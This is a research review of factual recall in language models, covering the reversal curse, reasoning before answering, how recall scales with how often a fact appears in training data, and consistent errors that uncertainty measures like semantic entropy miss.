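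### The reversal curse

A model that learned "A is B" often fails when the question gives B and asks for A. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and it has a large effect on WikiProfile's results because a model has to pass both reverse questions to count as knowing a fact.

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Without the reverse questions, the share of encoded facts that it couldn't recall would fall from 35% to 17%. Across the larger models, 40–50% of the errors were on facts that the model got wrong only in the reverse questions. PopQA has only direct questions, such as what George Rankin's occupation was, so a "recall failure" in WikiProfile would often count as a right answer in PopQA.

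The popularity comparison also uses all four questions. The answer to a reverse question is often the page's title, so for a rare fact the model must produce an obscure name, whereas the answer to a direct question may be a familiar place or year. The reverse questions could therefore account for much of the 21-point gap, though this is an inference. Comparing popular and rare facts on direct questions alone would test it.

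Some researchers take the reversal curse as a sign that a model stores a link in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because the curse vanished when the questions were multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that models have the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

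A correct multiple-choice answer shows that the model holds the fact in some form, which is enough for the argument that the information is in the weights. It doesn't necessarily show that the model has a link from Paterson to the band. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can go from the band to Paterson, the direction in which it learned the fact, and see that he matches the question.

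Rewording made much less difference than reversal. In 104 comparisons between a question close to Wikipedia's phrasing and a more conversational version, none showed a significant difference in how often models passed. This is compatible with the memory-strength scores of Li and colleagues, which depend on answers changing between wordings, because a model can miss different facts in each wording and still pass the same number overall.

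### Thinking before answering

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, so the gains didn't come only from more varied guesses that were sometimes right. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, did give more varied answers, getting more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently.

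For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking cut the gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Rare facts gained more points because the model had missed more of them to begin with, but thinking recovered a smaller share of those misses, about 55% compared with 73% for popular facts. A rare fact was 2.4 times as likely as a popular one to be missed before thinking, and four times as likely afterwards.

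*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations for why thinking helps with questions that need no working out, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and 1,000 template questions.

One explanation for why thinking helps recall is that writing more text gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer. In a test of this idea, the model's own thinking was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. Adding filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then lowered accuracy. Asked when the food scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the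 model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with either real thinking or long filler.

The other explanation is that writing down related facts while thinking helps the model recall the answer, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with thinking switched off. This list helped more than meaningless text of the same length. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. While thinking, it listed the kings in order, and when given the first nine as a list, it correctly named Birendra.

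Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two question sets, so filler alone gave most of the improvement when the model answered once. The related facts mattered more when Gekhman and colleagues let the model try up to 100 times and counted a question as answered if any attempt was right. This measures which facts a model can recall at all, and filler never matched ordinary thinking on it.

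Since the model supplies these reminders itself, some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check each intermediate fact with a web search. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false reminders and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The difference was much smaller but still present. Keeping only the attempts with true intermediate facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the template questions. False reminders therefore seem to mislead the model, but they explain only a small part of its errors.

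Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same benefit in other models when they compared answers with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. With thinking, the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, and that of Olmo 3 7B rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with only 1.5 billion weights gained less than one point, which is what we would expect if it had few stored facts to find.

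### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

Letting a model think before it answers doesn't change its weights, so it can't show whether training can affect storage and recall separately. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) kept the training on a set of facts the same and varied only what the model had learned beforehand.

They made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and started from Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. They trained one copy of the model on 1,000 of the pairs in five request forms, including a plain statement, a question and an instruction to name the capital. They trained another copy on the same pairs written only as statements. They then trained both copies identically on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y." Each new fact appeared about eleven times.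 The table shows how often each copy gave the right capital for the new countries. Neither stage of training included the last four forms in the table.

| Request form | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| – Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

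Both copies had learned the new facts almost perfectly, but one never produced them when the prompt began with a dash and ended with a colon. Four times as much training on the same statements left its score on these prompts at zero. When "is" replaced the colon, as in "– Capital of X is", the same model scored 94.8%.

The other copy had gained a skill that carried over from one fact to another. When Jang and colleagues repeated the early training with the wrong capital for every country, the model still answered 68% of the later questions in the two colon-ended forms. When the early training used currencies instead of capitals, it answered 94%. They also traced the effect to the numbers the model computes just before it answers. Copying those numbers from a request that worked into one that failed raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and copying them from a request about a different country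 raised it nearly as much.

This is direct evidence that a model can store a fact firmly but be unable to give it in another form, and that exposure to the fact doesn't determine whether it can. The case is extreme, though, because the models were small, the facts were artificial, and ordinary models have been trained on questions in every common form. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, which had learned more of these forms before the experiment, already scored 60% on the dash-and-colon form without the early training. The experiment also gave every new fact the same number of exposures, so it can't show whether rarity makes facts hard to retrieve.

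#### Whether popular facts gain from appearing in more forms

Popular facts may be easier to retrieve because they appear in more kinds of text. People write about Edgar Allan Poe in biographies, lists, captions and quiz questions, and each form may give a model another way to reach the same fact, while a fact about George Rankin sits in one sentence on one page. This is only an inference, since none of these studies tests it.

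The results of Jang and colleagues count against the simplest version of this view. When they wrote 20% of the new facts in five forms and the rest only as statements, the model could give 74% of the statement-only facts in the dash-and-colon form. Practice on some facts helped with others, so a model that has learned to answer questions about popular subjects should be able to do the same for Rankin. Varying the statements themselves did almost nothing. Writing 5% of the facts as varied statements raised the score on the dash-and-colon form to only 0.3%, compared with 38% when the same share was written in the five forms.

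Seeing a fact written in more ways might still help a model answer reverse questions. A page about Oasis would name the band before the club, and a page about the Boardwalk would name the club before the band. A popular fact is more likely than a rare one to appear in both orders. That would give popular facts an advantage on reverse questions, which account for about half of GPT-5's recall failures, although none of these studies measured it.

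### Better recall without new facts

If a model stores rare facts but can't retrieve them, rewarding it for right answers should help it recall them, even if the training never includes those facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The models had to answer without thinking first, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so that the models couldn't learn the test answers during training.

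| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The facts behind these gains were mostly in the models already. Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among the questions a model got wrong at a temperature of zero, the training fixed about 52% of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, but only 6–13% of those it had never answered correctly. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the answers that the trained ones gave on the first attempt. Much of the knowledge that seems to be missing from a single answer is therefore in the model, which gives the right answer a low probability.

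But the gains don't match what the stored-but-unreachable view predicts. PopQA covers more obscure subjects than Natural Questions, and the Llama model missed more of its questions, so the model should have gained more on PopQA. It gained half as much there as on Natural Questions, and nothing on SimpleQA. The other two models behaved similarly. Some of the improvement on Natural Questions may have come from learning which of several reasonable answers are counted as correct. Even so, many rare facts seem to be absent from models of this size, as they do from the small Gemma models.

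### Models released since Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

The newest models in WikiProfile's published results are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. In August 2026, Calderon and Yona restated the findings for the same 13 models in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a post on Google's research blog.

The closest measurements on newer models come from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on closed-book questions about long-tail facts with more than one documented answer. It counts recall as complete if a model gives all the documented answers, partial if it gives some, and failed if it gives none. Claude Opus 4.8's recall was complete 44% of the time, partial 50% of the time and failed 5% of the time. Kimi K3 had the highest rate of complete recall, at 52%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at about 50%.

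A failure rate of 5% on long-tail questions fits the idea that the leading models have stored something about most such facts, but questions with several right answers are also easier to get partly right. The study had no passage task, so it can't distinguish an answer the model never stored from one it failed to recall. Thinking also helped the newer models. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, close to the 15 points it added to the share of WikiProfile facts that Gemini 3 Pro knew.

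## Tests that count or control how often a model saw a fact

Page views can't show whether exposure itself improves recall, so some researchers have searched a model's training text and counted how often each fact appears. Others have trained a model and set how often it would see each fact. Counting works with real facts and fairly large models, but the subjects still differ in other ways. Setting the exposure count removes those differences, but researchers have so far done this only with invented facts and small models.

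### Counting documents, then removing them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first large counts of how often facts appear in training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They found these documents with entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to a database entry. A machine with 128 processor cores took about three weeks to link 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

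The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of closed-book TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Results on Natural Questions were similar. Counting documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, neither of these simpler counts correlated with accuracy.

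Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder. They took Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the Wikipedia page in front of them, and compared each person's answer with the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. So the rare questions are not harder to understand, but because people could read the page, the test doesn't show whether the facts are harder to remember.

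Kandpal and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining a model without some of its training documents. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document that matched any of them, and trained a second model on the rest. This removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletions could lower accuracy only slightly there.

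This is good evidence that models answer popular questions correctly because of what they read about them. But the experiment compares training on all of the documents with training on none of them, so it doesn't show how recall changes between ten exposures and a thousand. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted. Questions whose documents they had kept would have been a better check, because any drop there would come from the shorter training.

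### What a count includes and what it misses

All of these counts assume that a text mentioning two names together also states the fact that connects them. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. For a question about the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, for example, a matching page might say who designed the Chrysler Building without mentioning that record. If only 33% of matching documents state the fact, a count of 30 could mean that the model saw it about ten times.

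Requiring the names to be closer together removes some of these false matches. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted only sentences that contain both names, such as one that describes the Boeing 747 as an airliner made by Boeing Commercial Airplanes. This rule misses a fact spread over two sentences, such as "Dante was a poet. He was born in Florence."

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often names appear together in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model reads at one time. A long document fills several sequences, so the model may never read two of its names together. Counts over whole documents were about 6% higher. Kandpal and colleagues found a much larger error in their check, where two thirds of the matching documents didn't contain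 the full answer.

Names are a bigger source of error. A text about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia using Wikipedia's own links, entity linking, and software that works out what words like "he" or "the team" refer to, and compared this with searching for names as strings of characters. When many passages were retrieved for each subject, the labelled index was right more than 97% of the time. Searching for the subject's official name was right 84% of the time, and this fell to 27% when the search also included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

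Gottesman and colleagues also trained models with up to a billion weights on this labelled text and tested them on PopQA. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or mentions of the subject or the answer alone. The same was true of models trained on much more than Wikipedia. Studies that rely on page views have therefore probably understated how closely recall follows exposure.

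Even an accurate count gives every mention equal weight. Among facts whose two names appeared together more than 1,000 times, the model was more likely to answer correctly when a higher share of the passages gave both names in full instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models also forget common facts. In their comparison of saved copies of the model from different points in training, it had forgotten about 5% of the most frequent facts and learned about 8% of the rarest, those with one to ten matching passages.

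### Recall against frequency in open models

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested recall in copies of OLMo 7B saved during training. The test covered 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, the researchers counted the documents in the model's training text that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris". Accuracy in English reached about 80% after about 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the remaining 1.5 trillion.

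At the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a correlation this high was presumably calculated across groups of facts with similar frequencies, which hides the variation within each group.

Another test by Liu and colleagues shows that variation. For each language, they found the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. The table shows five of the 12 languages.

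| Language | Best threshold | Facts sorted correctly | Recalled despite being below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The threshold was accurate on the English facts, but only slightly more accurate than predicting that the model would recall all of them, since the model recalled about 80%. The model usually recalled facts that appeared in more than 108 documents, but it got about 200 of them wrong, a sixth of all the English facts.

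In Arabic the errors went the other way, and nearly all were facts that the model recalled although they were rare in Arabic text. Liu and colleagues found that most of these facts were common in English and that the model had carried them over. This transfer was limited and occurred mainly for certain kinds of fact involving names. Exposure to a fact in one language can therefore partly make up for a lack of exposure in another. Counts for Spanish and French are also harder to interpret because the search doesn't separate documents by language. A pair such as "France" and "Paris", for example, is spelled the same in French and English.

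Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million weights, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave the model the same sentence with different endings, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by each of several cities, and took the most probable version as its answer. The models got 26–33% of the facts right when fewer than 1,024 sentences contained both names, and 79–89% when more did. The study also fitted a formula for the probability of a right answer:

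*F*(*x*) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^*α*

Here *x* is the number of matching sentences and *α* measures how efficiently a model learns from them. The best model, a Llama design with 360 million weights, had an *α* of 0.12. The formula gives it a 12% chance of answering correctly with no matching sentences, 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The chance is above zero even with no matching sentences because the model can guess among the options and the count misses some exposures.

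The formula rises too slowly for common facts. This model got 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 sentences right, but the formula reaches 85% only at more than two million sentences.

The two studies that trained on Wikipedia disagree about which facts benefit from a larger model. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rarer facts, including those with 128 or fewer matching sentences, but not reliably on the most common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and had little effect below that. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, since comparing the probabilities a model gives to several sentences can detect memories too weak for it to write the answer.

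Merullo and colleagues studied models' internal numbers instead of their answers. For some kinds of fact, a single linear calculation converts a model's numbers for any subject into those for the answer, for example from the musician Miles Davis to "trumpet". They tested 25 kinds of fact and found that such a calculation worked consistently once a kind's subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion weights), and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. For kinds of fact that passed the threshold early in training, the calculation also worked early.

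These thresholds are much higher than the 108 documents that best separated recalled from missed facts in English. A model can evidently recall a fact well before it organises all facts of that kind in this regular way.

### One fact stated in two directions

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* reports that OLMo 2 13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Both statements express the same fact and use the same two names, so the number of documents containing both names is identical and cannot explain the difference.

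The experiment used four relations that hold in both directions: siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places. It counted each name in the 11 terabytes of Dolma and paired names that appeared at least 100,000 times with much rarer ones, some of which appeared fewer than 1,000 times. OLMo 2 models recognised more of these facts when the famous name came first. When both names were famous, the order made no significant difference.

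One possible reason is that most texts mentioning Raul are about Diego, so the model learns to go from the famous brother to the obscure one. But the test counts a fact as recognised if the model answers "Yes" or "True" to any of up to 36 combinations of name variants, and all of the statements are true. A model that was simply more likely to agree with sentences that begin with a famous name would produce the same pattern. If the effect is real, recall depends on the direction of the question and the frequency of each name, as well as on how often the model saw the fact.

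### Invented people seen a set number of times

Synthetic biographies avoid the problems of counting, because the researcher writes the facts and knows how many times each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li introduced the design in 2024. Each invented person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a city of work. The researcher assigns these at random, so frequently seen people don't differ from rarely seen ones in any other way.

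Allen-Zhu and Li found that varying the phrasing of the biographies makes the facts extractable, as Lu and Zhang (2026) put it in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, meaning that the model can give them when asked. Rewording adds no new facts, but it probably helps because a model that sees only one fixed text can learn each fact as the continuation of the exact words before it, whereas varied texts share little except the person's name and the fact.

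Lu and Zhang used the same kind of biography to measure recall after different numbers of exposures. They were comparing ways of storing numbers during training, and the results here are from the standard 16-bit format. They divided the people into nine equal groups. The model saw each person in the first group once, each person in the second group twice, each person in the third group four times, and so on up to 256 times. Each exposure was a new biography with its six sentences in random order, and each sentence used one of five templates. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence in one of those templates and checked whether its next token was the first token of the fact.

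The more realistic version of the experiment used a training text of a billion tokens, made by inserting biographies of 20,000 people into ordinary web pages. The biographies made up 7% of the text, and the model had 42.5 million weights. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall then rose steeply, from below 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

This is the clearest evidence that exposure itself improves recall, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. Going from one exposure to eight made little difference, but going from ten to 100 moved most of the facts from missed to recalled.

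The number of exposures a fact needs isn't fixed, however. When Lu and Zhang trained a similar model on biographies alone, it recalled about half of the facts it had seen one to eight times. That run was about 65 million tokens long, so a fact with eight exposures came up once every 8 million tokens on average, compared with once every 125 million in the web version. The web version left more time between exposures for the model to overwrite each fact, and most of the text in between was of a different kind. This may explain the difference in recall, but the two runs also differed in vocabulary and in the number of people, and Lu and Zhang didn't vary the spacing separately.

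Varied wording could explain some of the rise, since a person seen more often also appears in more templates. A fact seen once has a 20% chance of appearing in the template used for the test, and a fact seen eight times has an 83% chance. But the model rarely learned facts it saw eight times in web text, although most of them had appeared in the test template at least once. The number of exposures must therefore matter beyond whether a fact appeared in that template.

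The rise is much steeper than the one Kandpal and colleagues measured, where BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% to 55% as the number of relevant documents increased a thousandfold. Two features of real data would flatten the curve. Facts differ in how many exposures they need, so averaging over them combines many steep curves that rise at different points into one shallow curve. Errors in the counts also put facts in the wrong groups, which makes neighbouring groups look more alike.

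Lu and Zhang had the model finish a sentence of a kind it saw in training and didn't try reworded questions. Their test is therefore closer to Calderon and colleagues' test for an encoded fact than to ordinary question answering. The model might need more than 100 exposures to answer a differently worded question about the same person.

### Repeating a statement and varying it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether many copies of one statement can replace varied ones. They taught pretrained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." In one condition, the models trained on the same statement in two layouts. In the other, they trained on 24 different examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences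 of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

The test questions were new to the models. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one, so the models could often state a fact they could not apply. After training on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points.

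More repetition didn't close this gap. When O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated training to 192 steps, the model still did well on questions that asked for the fact but showed no consistent improvement in using it. Training on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact, with no examples of using it, cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Jang and colleagues found that practice with several request forms helped much more than rewording the statements, so the question-like prompts may explain most of the improvement here too.

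O'Neill and colleagues also taught the 4-billion-weight model twenty facts one after another and then tested the first nineteen. Under strict marking, the model got 1% of the questions right after repeated statements and 46% after varied examples. A second experiment showed that varied examples do not make a memory last longer, despite this gap. The researchers taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the two stages separately. The figures are the share of questions about the first fact that the model still got right.

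| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact had no clear effect on whether it remembered that fact. Whether it did depended on the training that followed, and narrow repetition of later facts did far more damage to earlier ones than varied text did. Varied text may therefore make popular facts easier to use, but this experiment gives no reason to think it also protects them from being forgotten.

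The forgotten facts had not disappeared from the weights either. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after all twenty lessons. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to a plain statement of each of these facts. In the median case, that probability kept 69% of the increase it had gained when the model learned the fact. This supports the view of Calderon and colleagues that a model can answer wrongly about a fact it has stored.

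In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) chose 100 real people and places, some common and some rare in OLMo's training text. They trained three models further on about 9,000 up-to-date Wikipedia pages that mention these subjects. They counted a subject as learned if the model scored at least 60% on ten questions about it. By that rule, the models learned few of the rare subjects and retained few of the ones they learned.

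The average scores, however, suggest that the new pages helped rare and common subjects by a similar amount. At its best point in this training, OLMo 7B rose from 33% to 42% on rare subjects and from 49% to 56% on common ones. The other two models, both versions of Llama, also gained about equally on the two groups. Rare subjects started further below 60% because the models had seen them less before this training, so the same improvement raised fewer of them past that threshold.

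Mousavi and colleagues also trained a Llama model with a billion weights on the 100 subjects' own pages, repeating them 100 times. Its scores peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its predictions of the text improved steadily before levelling off. Training on one page 100 times, with little else in between, is clearly not equivalent to training on 100 mentions spread over ordinary text.

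### A null result about reading

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason better about familiar subjects and found no clear effect of frequency. It used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, with 12 questions for each, and made versions in which invented names and numbers replaced the real ones. The models were given the document in both cases. However, all nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

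If familiarity comes from exposure, removing names should reduce accuracy most when those names were common in the training text. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3 7B Think by counting how often each document's names appeared in its training data. The correlation between the average count and the drop in accuracy was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is weakly opposite to the predicted direction and compatible with no relationship.

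This result is compatible with the others because it concerns reading comprehension rather than recall. The documents contain the information needed to answer, and the score shows how much worse the model reads them when the names are unfamiliar. Exposure could strongly affect whether a model remembers a fact and still have little effect on how well it understands a document containing that fact.

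The test could also have missed a real effect. All the documents cover famous topics, which limits how much their frequencies differ, and the average count can hide a mixture of common and rare names. Each document has only 12 original questions, so one changed answer moves its original score by 8 points, more than this model's average drop of about 5. Tighidet and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out an influence of exposure.

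### From small models to large ones

Controlled tests establish that seeing a fact more often makes a model more likely to recall it, but their exact numbers don't carry over to current systems. The largest model that Lu and Zhang trained had under 100 million weights, and no run used more than a billion tokens. Leading models are thousands of times larger and train on trillions of tokens. Larger models seem to need fewer exposures. The thresholds found by Merullo and colleagues suggest this, and Smith and colleagues found the same for whole research topics. But longer training puts more text between two exposures to the same fact, which may raise the number needed. The range of 10 to 100 exposures could therefore be too high or too low for a large model.

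Extending a trend to much larger models is also risky. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 matching documents, and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending that line, they estimated that a model might need around a quadrillion weights to do well on such questions, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model. This estimate assumes that the training data and methods stay the same, but Smith and colleagues found very different recall in two models of the same size, 8 billion weights.

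None of these experiments measured memory strength, because they scored whether the model gave or preferred the right answer, not how much its answers varied between wordings. More exposures probably also make answers steadier, but the evidence for that still comes from comparing question sets, or popular subjects with obscure ones. A researcher could test it directly with the synthetic biographies by asking each question in seven wordings about people the model saw 1 to 256 times. They could then calculate the score of Li and colleagues for each group and see whether it rises with recall.

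## Whether steady answers show that a model knows the fact

Measures based on agreement, such as the paraphrase score and semantic entropy, indicate knowledge only if steady answers are usually right. The argument for this is that most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a guessing model's answers should vary.

Wrong answers often vary. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right variant, KRAS G12C, in one sample and the wrong one, G12D, in another. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations and developed semantic entropy to detect them. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in their tests, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached only 0.69, although it could in principle detect errors of any kind. They infer from this that confabulations are a main source of error.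 That inference depends on how good the classifier was, and Tan and colleagues later got slightly better results from a similar classifier than from semantic entropy.

OATML lists cases that semantic entropy will miss, including those where the model learned wrong facts in training. In a 2024 University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

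### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer consistently. They took each question that a model got wrong at a temperature of zero and sampled 15 more answers at 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they counted the mistake as a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, on trivia questions and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

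An invented example shows what this does to agreement as a signal. Both models answer 1,000 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong every time (self-consistent) | 50 | 50 |
| Right every time | 300 | 700 |
| Share of steady answers that are right | 86% | 93% |
| Share of errors that are steady | 10% | 25% |

A steady answer from the large model is more likely to be correct than one from the small model. But checking for disagreement between repeated answers would miss a quarter of the large model's errors, compared with a tenth of the small model's.

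The low sampling temperature makes self-consistent errors look more common. Suppose a model has two one-word candidates and gives the wrong one 81% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it gives the wrong one 95% of the time, so all 15 samples are wrong in about 45% of cases, compared with 4% at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would vary at a higher temperature. This may explain part of the trend with model size, if larger models concentrate more probability on their preferred answer.

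Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

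The sharp drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. An error that never varies has an entropy of 0, the most certain score possible, so a right answer can at best tie with it. If every self-consistent error scored exactly 0, an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of the right answers also scored 0. The drop for the other methods is more informative, because none of them measures agreement. The model's internal numbers for a right answer also look more like those for a self-consistent error than those for an error that varies.

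Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest it may be common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from the later stage of training in which models learn from example answers.

### Checking one model against another

Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's internal numbers, and combined its score with that of the classifier trained on the first model's. The last row of the table shows the result. Even second models with 3 billion weights helped a little, but larger ones helped more. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the 7-billion version, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's classifier. The larger model was probably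 better informed, so this improvement would not be available to someone already running the best model.

The 9.6% figure also makes the models look more independent than they are, because it is a percentage of all questions, including those the Llama model got right. If Llama got 60% of them right, for example, the two models would share 24% of Llama's errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Shared errors were more common among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Multiple choice encourages this overlap because there are only three wrong options, so the rate for open questions is probably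 lower. But since more accurate models shared more errors, checking one model's answer against another's may become less useful as models improve.

### Why a famous subject can attract a steady wrong answer

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but many texts mention him alongside Chicago, where he lived and began his political career. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is relying on a real association, but not one about his birthplace. Because the association is strong, the model may give the same wrong answer every time. It has no such association for an obscure person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Brenda Johnston, for whom a model might write "Portland" because it is a plausible city.

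Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the errors, they blocked the part of the computation that carries information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as association-driven, and otherwise as unrelated to the person. They then divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

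| | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Association-driven error | 1% | 14% |
| Unrelated error | 94% | 34% |

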